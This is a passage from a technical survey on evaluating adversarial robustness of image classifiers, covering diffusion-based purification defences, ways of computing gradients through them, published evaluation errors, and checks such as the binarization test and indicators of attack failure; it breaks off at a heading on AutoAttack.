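Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced the best-known such defence, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It first adds random noise η to the input:

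x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · η

Here t is the number of noising steps, and α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. With the noise schedule in Lee and Kim's experiments, 100 steps multiply the image by about 0.95 and add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.06. The noise is therefore about five times the size of the largest permitted perturbation, and the designers hoped it would mask the perturbation.

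The defence then removes the noise. A neural network n estimates the noise in the current image, and each step subtracts a small part of this estimate and adds a little fresh noise:

x(t−1) = [ x(t) − βₜ · n(x(t), t) / √(1 − α(t)) ] / √(1 − βₜ) + √βₜ · η

The constant βₜ, between 0.0001 and 0.02 in this schedule, sets the size of the step. After the last step, the image goes to the classifier.

DiffPure needs enough noise to remove the perturbation, but too much destroys the content of the image. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own purification defence, tested DiffPure with different amounts of noise. Increasing the number of noising steps from 100 to 150 raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.38% to 87.89%.

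### Four ways to obtain the gradient

BPDA with the identity is the method that needs the least computation. It works much less well against diffusion than against simpler purifiers, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* suggests this is because blurring filters and JPEG compression change clean images little, whereas diffusion changes their structure even when there is no perturbation to remove.

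The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method to compute gradients through its denoising steps. These steps approximate the solution of a differential equation, and solving a second equation in the opposite direction gives the gradient. The solver recalculates the intermediate images instead of storing them, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. The gradient would be exact if the solver were perfect, but a real solver moves in finite steps, and the images it recalculates can drift away from those the defence produced.

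Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. For example, an attacker might differentiate through ten steps instead of the defence's 100. This gives the exact gradient of a slightly different defence. The attacker then tests the finished adversarial example on the real defence. Unlike BPDA, this method uses the surrogate in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, but it can work if the surrogate behaves like the purifier.

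The last method, gradient checkpointing, computes the exact gradient and saves memory by repeating some of the computation. In the forward pass, the software stores only the image after each step and the random numbers needed to repeat it. Then it goes through the steps in reverse. For each one, it loads the stored image, reruns the step while recording every operation, applies the chain rule and deletes the record. *DiffAttack* (2023) also saves memory, by handling the computation in segments, and adds a loss that pushes intermediate images away from the values they would otherwise take.

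| Method | Gradient | Memory for the purifier | Time per gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity BPDA | A crude approximation | No record of the steps | One purification |
| Adjoint | Exact only with a perfect solver | Constant | One purification and a second solve in the opposite direction |
| Surrogate | Exact for a shorter process | Grows with the number of surrogate steps | A forward and backward pass through the shorter process |
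| Checkpointing | Exact | One image per step, plus the full record of one step | Two purifications and one backward pass |

Even efficient code takes a long time to compute gradients. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) measured about 17 seconds per gradient for a CIFAR-10 image on one A100 graphics processor, with either one random draw or ten in parallel. With 128 draws, it took about 53 seconds. An attack with 100 steps and ten draws can therefore take 28 minutes per image. If no attack stopped early, the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set would take more than six months on one processor.

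Evaluators therefore use small samples. Kassis and colleagues used 256 images, and Lee and Kim used 512. With 256 images, a measured accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so small differences between attacks are weak evidence that one attack is stronger.

### Lee and Kim's re-evaluation

Lee and Kim tested five defences on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Three of them, DiffPure, GDMP and ADP, purify images with diffusion or a closely related method. DISCO predicts clean colour values for each pixel, and SODEF uses a differential equation meant to return a disturbed input to a stable point. For most of the defences, the stronger attack was PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step. Lee and Kim differentiated through the defence directly where memory allowed, and otherwise through a surrogate.

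| Defence | Earlier method | Accuracy | Direct or surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| SODEF | Adjoint | 57.8% | 49.3% |

The SODEF result reverses the original conclusion. The classifier alone kept 53.7% accuracy, so the defence appeared to raise accuracy by four points under the adjoint attack but lowered it by about four under the direct one. Purification also lowered accuracy when Lee and Kim combined it with adversarial training, which the DiffPure paper had reported as an improvement. One adversarially trained classifier kept 69.0% accuracy by itself, 58.2% behind a purifier with 100 noising steps and 53.0% with 200.

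Weak gradients can also lead designers to choose the wrong version of a defence. At each denoising step, GDMP nudges the image towards the original input to preserve its content, a technique called guidance. Under BPDA, accuracy was 74% to 76% with either of two types of guidance or with none. Under surrogate gradients, it was 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% when the guidance used squared pixel differences and 6.9% when it used a measure of structural similarity. The structural similarity version had the highest accuracy on clean images, so designers who relied on BPDA would have had good reason to choose it. It is probably weaker because guidance brings back part of the perturbation along with the image's content.

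Lee and Kim also found PGD stronger than AutoAttack. With surrogate gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 46.8% under PGD and 63.6% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack relies heavily on AutoPGD, which decides when to shorten its steps by checking whether the loss has risen. Random purification probably makes that check unreliable. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with averaged gradients, computed through the full defence if memory allows and through a surrogate otherwise.

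Other defence researchers have accepted much of this criticism. *ADBM* notes that recent work had identified the adjoint attack as flawed, and that the surrogate is still insufficient because it does not compute the full gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) uses checkpointing to compute exact gradients, and replaces AutoAttack with PGD.

### Errors in supposedly exact gradients

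Kassis and colleagues examined earlier checkpointing code and report problems in every implementation. Checkpointing is exact only if the second run of each step repeats the first, and small differences can ruin the result. A common software library for diffusion equations converts the starting time into its own number format. If the checkpointing code keeps the time in a different format, rounding makes the two runs call the denoising network at slightly different times. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image with DiffPure's usual 100 steps, the resulting error was as large as the true gradient, the same size as if the computed gradient had been zero.

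Guided defences need more care because the input both sets the starting point for the noise and serves as the target of the guidance at every denoising step. The guidance is itself the gradient of a distance, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which automatic differentiation libraries do not keep by default. When Kassis and colleagues ignored the guidance's dependence on the input for GDMP, the error in the computed gradient had a norm at least a hundred times that of the true gradient.

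MimicDiffusion, the most extreme case, generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attacker who omits the second derivatives has no meaningful gradient. Kassis and colleagues attribute the defence's published accuracy of over 92% to this omission.

They also found a fault in the code for DiffHammer, a 2024 attack. It ran the purifier with small steps but computed gradients as if the stored images had come from larger steps. Most earlier attacks also averaged the gradient over only 10 to 20 draws. In a test on one image, the gradient kept getting steadier up to about 64 draws.

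Comparing each image recalculated in the backward pass with the corresponding image from the forward pass can catch many of these errors. The two should match exactly. Kassis and colleagues checked their own code this way at every step. The comparison would not catch missing guidance gradients, because leaving out a derivative does not change the images.

The next table compares published results for CIFAR-10 with results from the corrected code. The scores for the first two defences use one purification per image, and the score for the last uses a majority vote over 128 purifications.

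| Defence | Attack in the published evaluation | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy with corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 70.6% | 48.1% |
| GDMP | Attack on the classifier alone | 90.1% | 19.5% |
| MimicDiffusion | Attack without guidance gradients | 92.7% | 25.8% |

The DiffPure and GDMP attacks used only ten steps, so longer attacks could lower these figures further. Liu and colleagues' earlier attack on DiffPure, which used checkpointed gradients, left 62.1% accuracy, 14 points more than with the corrected code.

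For DiffPure, however, the corrected gradients did no better than Lee and Kim's surrogate, which had already reduced accuracy to 46.8%. In a separate test with a majority vote of ten, exact gradients left 39.5% accuracy and the surrogate 43.8%. The difference is 11 images out of 256, though Kassis and colleagues consider it unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better. The surrogate seems to be a good substitute when the defence uses no guidance, and much easier to implement correctly.

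An evaluator can also compare an exact-gradient attack with BPDA, which treats the cleaning step as the identity when computing gradients. If the exact-gradient attack does no better, its gradient probably contains a mistake. Under one scoring rule, the published attack with faulty checkpointing left DiffPure with 36.9% accuracy, while BPDA left it with 32.8%. For GDMP, the figures were 31.1% and 27.7%. These comparisons are rough because different teams ran the attacks with different optimisers.

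### How much of the remaining accuracy is luck

Diffusion purification is random, so the result of an evaluation also depends on the scoring rule. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing an example on one purification underestimates the risk from an attacker who can submit it repeatedly. Under its stricter rule, an attack succeeds if any of several purifications leads to a wrong answer. Kassis and colleagues applied this rule with corrected gradients and ten purifications, and measured an accuracy of 17.2% for DiffPure and 7.0% for GDMP.

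These figures overstate the attack's strength. The evaluators checked ten purifications at every step of a 100-step attack and stopped at the first error, so they could test up to 1,000 random purifications of each image. This procedure also counts errors that occur by chance and not because of the attack. The clean accuracy listed beside these results, 89.1% for DiffPure, comes from a single purification per image. A fair comparison would also test up to 1,000 purifications of each unattacked image and count the image as misclassified if any of them produced an error.

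A majority vote depends less on luck. Kassis and colleagues recommend it as a way to deploy these defences as well as to score them, and tested it with different numbers of purified copies:

| Copies in the vote | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 39.5% | 16.8% |
| 128 | 47.7% | 32.8% |

Accuracy rose with the number of copies even though the attack on 128 copies also averaged 128 gradients per step. Voting therefore seems to add some real protection, but purifying 128 copies took 26.5 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for one.

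Researchers disagree about whether averaged gradients suit these defences. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over all purifications makes the gradients conflict, and their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues reran this attack with corrected gradients. Under a majority vote of ten, it left DiffPure with 38.3% accuracy, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary attack, a difference of three images. Against GDMP, Wang's attack was clearly worse, leaving 25.4% accuracy compared with 16.8% for the ordinary attack.

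But under the stricter rule, the selective attack left DiffPure with 10.2% accuracy, while the ordinary attack left it with 17.2%. Kassis and colleagues attribute this difference to random variation, but a gap of 18 images is larger than chance would usually produce. Concentrating on vulnerable purifications may help an attacker who needs only one success but work poorly when the attacker has to win a vote.

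They also offer a theoretical argument against diffusion purification. The denoiser is itself a neural network that an attacker can mislead, although the defence's supporters expect it to return a natural image whatever the input. The theorem behind the argument describes the attack as changing the denoiser's parameters, but the weights stay the same and the perturbation changes only the denoiser's inputs and outputs. The proof shows that averaging gradients over independent purifications estimates the gradient of the probability of a wrong answer. This supports EOT as the right method, but it doesn't show how large a perturbation the attacker needs.

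Their strongest attack changes the threat model by limiting changes to the image with a learned measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. It applies smoothing filters whose weights vary across the image, which produces gradual changes that random noise does not easily cover. Even with majority voting, no CIFAR-10 or ImageNet system in the test kept more than 3.2% accuracy. This is good evidence that diffusion purification does not stop subtle changes in general, but it does not refute a claim about ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, because the attack does not stay within that bound.

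### The cost of adapting at test time

Purifiers are a kind of adaptive test-time defence, which runs an optimisation or adjusts itself for each input. ATAC, the correction for CLIP described earlier, is another example. Lee and Kim say their guideline generally follows the recommendations in a 2022 study of such defences by Croce, Gowal and colleagues, and adapts them to diffusion. These defences need extra computation for every input, so an evaluator should compare them with an ordinary robust classifier, which needs only one pass.

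Lee and Kim's own defence purifies each image eight times in a row, with less noise in the early rounds, and combines ten such runs, which takes 4,700 calls to the denoising network per image on CIFAR-10. It kept 55.8% accuracy under PGD, nine points more than DiffPure. An adversarially trained classifier of the same size kept 66.0%, though its accuracy on clean images was slightly lower, at 87.5% compared with 90.2%.

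On ImageNet, the purification defence had 42.2% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, compared with 39.1% for adversarial training. The attack used only 20 steps and relied on surrogate gradients for the purifier, so a stronger one could easily remove the three-point lead. On CIFAR-10, the same defence had 88.4% accuracy under BPDA, which treated the purifier as the identity in the backward pass. That result would have been misleading as the only test.

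### Noise levels that depend on the input

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, propose to choose the amount of noise separately for each image. They give the example of a dog that a purified classifier labels "frog" after 100 noising steps but "dog" after 60. Their method estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the image under the clean data. The score tends to be longer for unusual images, so the defence uses its length to set the number of steps:

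t(x) = r( ‖s(x)‖, t* )

where s is a network that estimates the score, t* is the usual number of steps and r is a fixed rule that adds more noise when the score is long. Sun and colleagues report that this improves both clean and robust accuracy when added to existing purifiers, including under an adaptive white-box attack.

The rule gives an attacker a new target, because a perturbation that keeps the score's norm small receives less noise and is more likely to survive. Sun and colleagues found that the norm grew with the perturbation budget, but they measured this with PGD, which does not optimise for a small norm unless its loss includes a term for it. The detector in *The Odds are Odd* relied on a similar statistical trace, which disappeared when the attack was designed to account for it.

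The number of steps, t(x), is also a whole number, so it changes in jumps. An attack that differentiates through the denoising steps but treats t(x) as fixed would miss any gain from reducing the noise. To capture that gain, an attacker could let the noise level vary continuously when computing gradients and pass the gradient straight through the rounding. BPDA that approximates the whole purifier with the identity would miss both this effect and the denoiser's response to the perturbation. On DiffPure, where the number of steps is fixed, Lee and Kim measured 81.5% accuracy with the identity, almost 35 points higher than with surrogate gradients.

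## Checks that show whether an attack has failed

Lee and Kim knew that treating the purifier as the identity function overstated DiffPure's accuracy under attack because a stronger attack gave a lower figure. Without a stronger attack, an evaluator needs other evidence to judge whether the defence was robust or the attack failed. Some checks need only the figures that papers usually report. Others use a record of the attack's run, or a copy of the defence with a known weakness.

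### Three forms of gradient masking

Many of these checks look for gradient masking, in which a system's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples although such examples exist. Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design. A network can also learn misleading gradients during training, with no single component to blame. They divide obfuscated gradients into three forms:

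| Form | What goes wrong | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | The gradient is missing or wrong | Rounding, or numerical errors | BPDA, or a more stable calculation |
| Stochastic | The gradient depends on a random draw | Random resizing and padding | EOT |
| Vanishing or exploding | The gradient shrinks or grows over a long computation | Defense-GAN's search | A change of variables |

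Shattered gradients can also come from differentiable operations, if following the gradient doesn't raise the loss over longer distances.

An attack can fail even when the defence does not cause gradient masking. Ensemble Diversity had usable gradients, but its designers' attack took steps too short to cross the permitted region. The signs below can reveal both this kind of failure and failures caused by masking.

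### Warning signs in the reported results

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious. Each contradicts something that would hold if the attacks were working properly.

The first check is whether a one-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attack could take the same single step and stop, so a well-run one should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss. This comparison is the main use of the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, in a modern evaluation, because its failure to break a defence is almost no evidence of robustness.

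Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks either, because a white-box attacker can run any black-box attack and also has the gradients. With thermometer encoding, adversarial examples made on another network reduced accuracy more than the designers' white-box attack did. The public leaderboard RobustBench flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if a black-box attack in its test suite finds a lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the evaluation is sound, because black-box attacks can also fail.

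Random search can also show that a gradient attack has failed. If 100,000 random points in the permitted region include an adversarial example, the gradient attack should have found one too. With a randomised defence, the evaluator must also submit the unaltered image repeatedly to see how often it is misclassified by chance. Tramèr and colleagues tried random perturbations on a generative classifier of handwritten digits, one of thirteen defences they evaluated, and its accuracy fell below 50% after a few thousand trials. They then found that the classifier got even unaltered images wrong 5% to 10% of the time, because its scores varied so much between draws. The random search had mostly exploited this variation rather than found perturbations that worked reliably.

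An attacker with a perturbation budget of 2ε can use every perturbation allowed at ε, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, and a much larger budget should lower it considerably. If measured accuracy stays flat, the attack is not using the larger budget. ATAC's measured accuracy rose when Su and Balogh enlarged the budget of an attack that ignored the defence's correction.

Finally, an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. Even a limited budget can make a claimed accuracy impossible. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. The classifier has to treat them all alike, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time.

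Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, applied this limit to a defence accepted at a leading security conference. Its designers claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5. In one setting, they also reported 94% accuracy under attack but 83% without an attack, the same anomaly as in ATAC's evaluation. Carlini reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% by changing one line of the evaluation code, which had applied BPDA to a transformation that did not need it. The designers then added a rounding step that the paper had not described. The new code did not apply BPDA where it was needed, and another one-line change broke this version too.

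A paper at the previous year's conference reported an attack success rate of about 30% at a budget of 2.5 on images with pixel values from 0 to 1, even though a budget of 1 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other.

These signs are evidence that the attack has failed. They do not show how robust the defence is, and a better attack may lower the measured accuracy by a little or a lot. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of these signs does not rule out masking. Mądry and colleagues ran all five checks when they evaluated adversarial training, which is one reason Athalye and colleagues believed that the defence did not rely on masking.

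### The error-correcting-codes defence

Verma and Swami's 2019 defence, described earlier, uses a separate network for each digit of a class's binary code. If an attack flips a few digits, the remaining ones should still identify the class. Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, about four times the maximum possible for any ten-class system at that budget.

They drew the opposite conclusion from the graph of accuracy against budget. Because accuracy fell rapidly as the budget grew, they called the graph "crucial evidence" of genuine robustness and argued that the defence did not rely on gradient masking. But a falling curve shows only that the attack works better with a larger budget. Accuracy can fall and still be far too high, so the evaluator also has to check that it drops to the value it must reach at large budgets.

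Tramèr and colleagues found the likely cause in the code, which squashes each network's output z and then takes repeated logarithms. The squashing function is the sigmoid:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with slope σ(z) · (1 − σ(z))

Such a chain can fail numerically even though every function in it has a derivative. At z = 20, exp(−z) is about 0.000000002. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + exp(−z) to 1, so it computes σ as exactly 1 and its slope as exactly 0. At z = −100, exp(−z) is too large for a 32-bit number, so a direct calculation gives σ = 0, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The attacker then gets a zero or invalid gradient, even though the network may be easy to fool.

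The attack described earlier, which avoids this chain, lowered accuracy from the reported 57% to below 5% at a budget of 0.031. It took up to 4,500 steps per image, with 100 steps from each of five random starting points for each of the nine wrong classes.

The case refutes the original evaluation, but error-correcting codes might still help in another design. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) changed the architecture and encouraged the networks to differ more. They report that these ensembles are more robust to adaptive attacks than ordinary ensembles, and that adversarial training designed for them improves robustness further.

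### The binarization test

Warning signs appear only when an evaluation goes visibly wrong. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a more direct check, planting an adversarial example and seeing whether the attack finds it. They compare a robustness claim to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by finding a faulty step, without proving the theorem false, and a reviewer should likewise be able to reject an evaluation without breaking the defence.

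The test needs a classifier with two parts: a feature extractor, usually every layer except the last, and a readout that turns the features into a decision. For each test image x, it works as follows:

1. Draw many random points well inside the permitted region around x, and at least one point on its boundary. Zimmermann and colleagues usually drew 999 inner points and one corner point, where every pixel value differs from the original by exactly ε.
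2. Pass x and all these points through the original feature extractor, which stays unchanged.
3. Train a new linear readout to put x and the inner points in class 0 and the boundary point in class 1. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the extractor and the new readout. Record whether it finds a permitted point in class 1.
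5. Try random points from the permitted region, roughly as many as the attack evaluated, and record whether any of them is in class 1.

The boundary point is an adversarial example for the new classifier by construction, so an attack that finds none has failed. The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. Leaving the extractor unchanged preserves any gradient masking inside it. The new readout's logits have the same range as the original's because extremely large or small logits can defeat a weak attack.

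The success rate of random search shows how easy the test is. If random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, a high score is weak evidence that the attack works. Adding more inner points makes the test harder. So does moving the decision boundary closer to the planted point, because fewer points then count as adversarial.

Zimmermann and colleagues varied the position of the boundary for one published defence and ran three attacks. The original defence kept 32.3% accuracy under PGD, 8.2% under AutoPGD and 0.7% under the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack. As the test became harder, PGD and AutoPGD scored lower, while the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, the strongest of the three, still found the planted example every time. But a good attack could fail a test that is too hard. They therefore recommend starting with the hardest version, making it easier until the attack succeeds almost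 every time, and checking that random search still does much worse.

### Detectors and the inverted test

A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the evaluator redraws the planted point until the detector accepts it, and the attack has to find a point in class 1 that the detector also accepts. Some attacks, such as feature matching, need a reference image from another class, so the evaluator adds points from outside the permitted region that the detector accepts, and trains the readout to put them in class 1.

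An attack could pass this version without taking the detector into account, because the detector was built for a different classification task and may reject hardly anything in the new one. The inverted version therefore plants a point that the detector rejects, and the attack must find a rejected point in class 1. An attack that takes the detector into account can be set up to find either accepted or rejected points. Zimmermann and colleagues count an evaluation as passing only if it passes both versions.

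### Thirteen published evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen peer-reviewed defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. The original evaluations of eleven defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven, consistent with the test results. The other two had not been broken, and their low scores led to new attacks.

One was a 2021 training method by Sarkar and colleagues. The original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because the evaluation code had not frozen the stored statistics that batch normalisation layers use to rescale a network's internal values. The network's behaviour therefore changed during the attack. Freezing these statistics and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the attack's success rate on the test to 100% and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

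The second was ML-LOO, a detector whose designers had attacked only the classifier. Their attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack that also matched the features of a clean image scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. EMPIR's evaluation aimed its attack away from the class the system predicted instead of the true class. If the system had already misclassified an image, the attack could push it back to the right answer. The test cannot reveal this mistake, because the new readout classifies every clean image correctly, so the predicted and true classes are always the same. In the other case, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

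Passing is therefore necessary for a good evaluation but not sufficient. An attack that passes has found a planted example for a simpler decision, and the original decision may be harder to change. The test also replaces the readout, so it can miss faults there. Zimmermann and colleagues reduced this problem for the error-correcting-codes defence by training an ensemble of binary readouts instead of one. They expect some designs, such as classifiers that compare likelihoods from generative models, to be difficult or impossible to adapt for the test.

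An attack can fail the test and still break a defence. Four of the study's improved attacks broke defences despite scoring below 0.95, including the attack on Mixup Inference that Tramèr and colleagues had said could be stronger. The score matters only when an attack fails to break a defence and the designers want to count that failure as evidence of robustness.

### Indicators of attack failure

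The binarization test can show that an attack is too weak, but not why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six measurements that link common failures to particular remedies:

| Indicator | When it signals a failure | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies sharply close to the image | Average over noise, as in EOT |
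| Silent success | An earlier point fooled the model but the final one does not | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss is still improving near the end | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The example fools the model used in the attack but not the full defence | Include the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

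Two of the indicators need a formula. For unstable predictions, the evaluator draws s random points within a small distance r of the image and computes

V = min( (1/s) · Σ |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|, 1 )

where L₀ is the loss at the image and Lᵢ the loss at point i. Pintor and colleagues used 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001, and counted V ≥ 0.1 as a failure. If the loss is 2.0 at the image and differs by 0.5 on average at the nearby points, V is 0.25, which is far more variation than so small a distance should produce.

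The indicator for incomplete optimisation is the improvement in the best loss over the attack's last ten steps, divided by the improvement over the whole run. A value of 1% or more suggests that the attack stopped too early.

In a silent success, an attack finds an adversarial example during its run but returns the last point, which no longer fools the model. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the versions of PGD in four popular attack libraries. A defence with an erratic loss benefits most, because the attack keeps finding adversarial examples and moving away from them. In the original evaluation of k-WTA, 23% of the images showed this failure.

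Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated seven defences with known flaws, using 100 images for each, and at least one indicator signalled a problem in every original evaluation. Applying the suggested remedies to the attacks reduced accuracy from 67% to 9% for k-WTA and from 74% to about 1% for a JPEG defence. Two indicators still signalled problems with the repaired attack on k-WTA, correctly, since Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced that defence's accuracy to almost zero. No indicator signalled a problem when PGD was used against an ordinary network (0% accuracy) or an adversarially trained one (48%).

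The indicator for unconstrained attacks is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoPGD without a budget on six published robust models, and it failed on between two and ten of the ten images tried per model. They call all six evaluations unreliable. The failures show that AutoPGD can get stuck on these models, but they don't show that the accuracy figures at a budget of 8/255 are much too high, because an unconstrained run explores images far from the original, where the loss may behave differently. Showing that the figures are much too high would require a stronger attack within that budget.

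Zimmermann and colleagues call these indicators passive because they monitor an ordinary attack for known symptoms. The binarization test is active because it runs the attack on a task with a known answer. The indicators are more useful for repairing an attack, since each suggests a cause. The active test can expose a fault that nobody has thought to measure, and it also works for attacks that don't use gradients. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

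### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A dispute that began in 2024 shows why both sides of a re-evaluation need checks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence loosely inspired by human vision. It makes four copies of an image at resolutions from 32×32 down to 4×4 pixels, adds noise and small random shifts, and gives the network all four at once. Separate classifiers then make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, on the idea that an attack on the final layer often leaves features of the true class in earlier layers.

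The CrossMax rule combines the classifiers' predictions. It subtracts each classifier's highest logit from all of that classifier's logits, then subtracts the highest resulting value for each class from all of that class's values. For each class, it keeps the median or the third-highest value, so that one overconfident classifier can't determine the result. This selection also makes the gradient hard to follow, because a small change to the image can change which classifier supplies the value, much as in k-WTA.

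Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 without adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five points above the best on RobustBench. They ran the version of AutoAttack designed for randomised models on 128 CIFAR-10 images and 512 CIFAR-100 images. After testing variants of CrossMax, they concluded that CrossMax was "very likely not accidentally masking gradients". Comparing accuracy under one attack can't show whether a defence masks gradients, because a variant that masks them more will also score higher.

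They also found that attacks on the model produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class. They took this as support for their hypothesis that a model with interpretable adversarial examples will be robust.

The final accuracy they listed for the strongest CIFAR-100 model without adversarial training is a possible warning sign. It was 48.2%, higher than the 40.6% and 37.3% they listed for the two attacks in the suite, but pooling the attacks should give an accuracy no higher than the lower of the two. The most likely explanation is that the final figure comes from classifying the finished images again with new random values, and that many of them no longer fooled the model. If so, the attacks had fitted their perturbations to particular random draws.

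*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), a re-evaluation by Jie Zhang, Carlini, Tramèr and others, attributes the defence's apparent robustness to gradient masking caused by its randomness and the way it combines predictions. It reports a spiky loss surface and a pass rate of only 60% on a unit test that plants adversarial examples, for which Zimmermann and colleagues require 95%. In the corrected version, adaptive attacks reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

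The first version reported accuracy close to zero, but its attack broke the threat model. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to the code that repeated PGD in rounds. Each round kept its perturbation within 8/255 of its starting image, but every round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total perturbation grew to about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after 20. The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. Measuring the largest difference between each final example and its original image would have caught it.

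Fort then ran his own attacks within the budget, on a model he describes as much stronger than the demonstration version Zhang's group had attacked. He reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 and calls the remaining robustness non-trivial. His figure doesn't conflict with the corrected 14%, because the two come from different models, and both are far below 48%.

He also questions whether every successful attack on the model should count as a failure of robustness. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of classes. Most people chose the same wrong class as the model, mistaking a house for a road and a sea for a mountain. If a perturbation changes what people see, the original label may no longer be right. But two selected images with a limited choice of answers cannot show how often this happens. The leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench kept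 42.7% accuracy at the same budget, so changes in what people see probably explain little of the fall to 14%.

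## Standard attack suites, automation and independent re-evaluation

Zhang's group and Fort disagreed over an attack written for a single defence. A standard suite runs the same attacks with the same settings on every model, which makes results comparable and mistakes in the attack code less likely. But a fixed suite does not account for whatever is peculiar to a defence. Researchers have therefore also tried to automate the discovery of adaptive attacks, first with a search program and more recently with language models.

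### Combining several attacks

As the first section explained, evaluators should pool their attacks and count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. Write c(i, a) = 1 if the system still classifies image i correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. With n images, the combined accuracy is

(1/n) · Σ over i of [ min over a of c(i, a) ]

The minimum has to be inside the sum. Taking the average for each attack first and then quoting the lowest average gives a figure that is never lower and often higher. A test with four images and two attacks shows the difference:

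| Image | Under attack A | Under attack B | Under both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Not robust |
| 2 | Wrong | Correct | Not robust |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Not robust |
| 4 | Correct | Correct | Robust |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 25% |

An attacker can fool the system on three of the four images, so the combined figure is 25%. Quoting the lower average would give 50%, and averaging the two attacks would overstate robustness even more, at 62.5%. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) list this kind of averaging among the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

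The separate averages do not determine the combined accuracy. If attack B had broken image 1 instead of image 3, both averages would be unchanged, but the combined accuracy would be 50%. In general, if two attacks leave accuracies p and q separately, the combined accuracy can be anywhere from p + q − 100% (or zero, if that is negative) to the lower of p and q.

For one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, the best single attack left 29.10% accuracy and the four attacks together left 26.93%. Of the 10,000 test images, the best attack missed 217 that another attack broke. On a well-known adversarially trained model, the gap was a single image. Combining attacks therefore matters most for defences on which each attack fails in a different way.

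### The four attacks in AutoAttack

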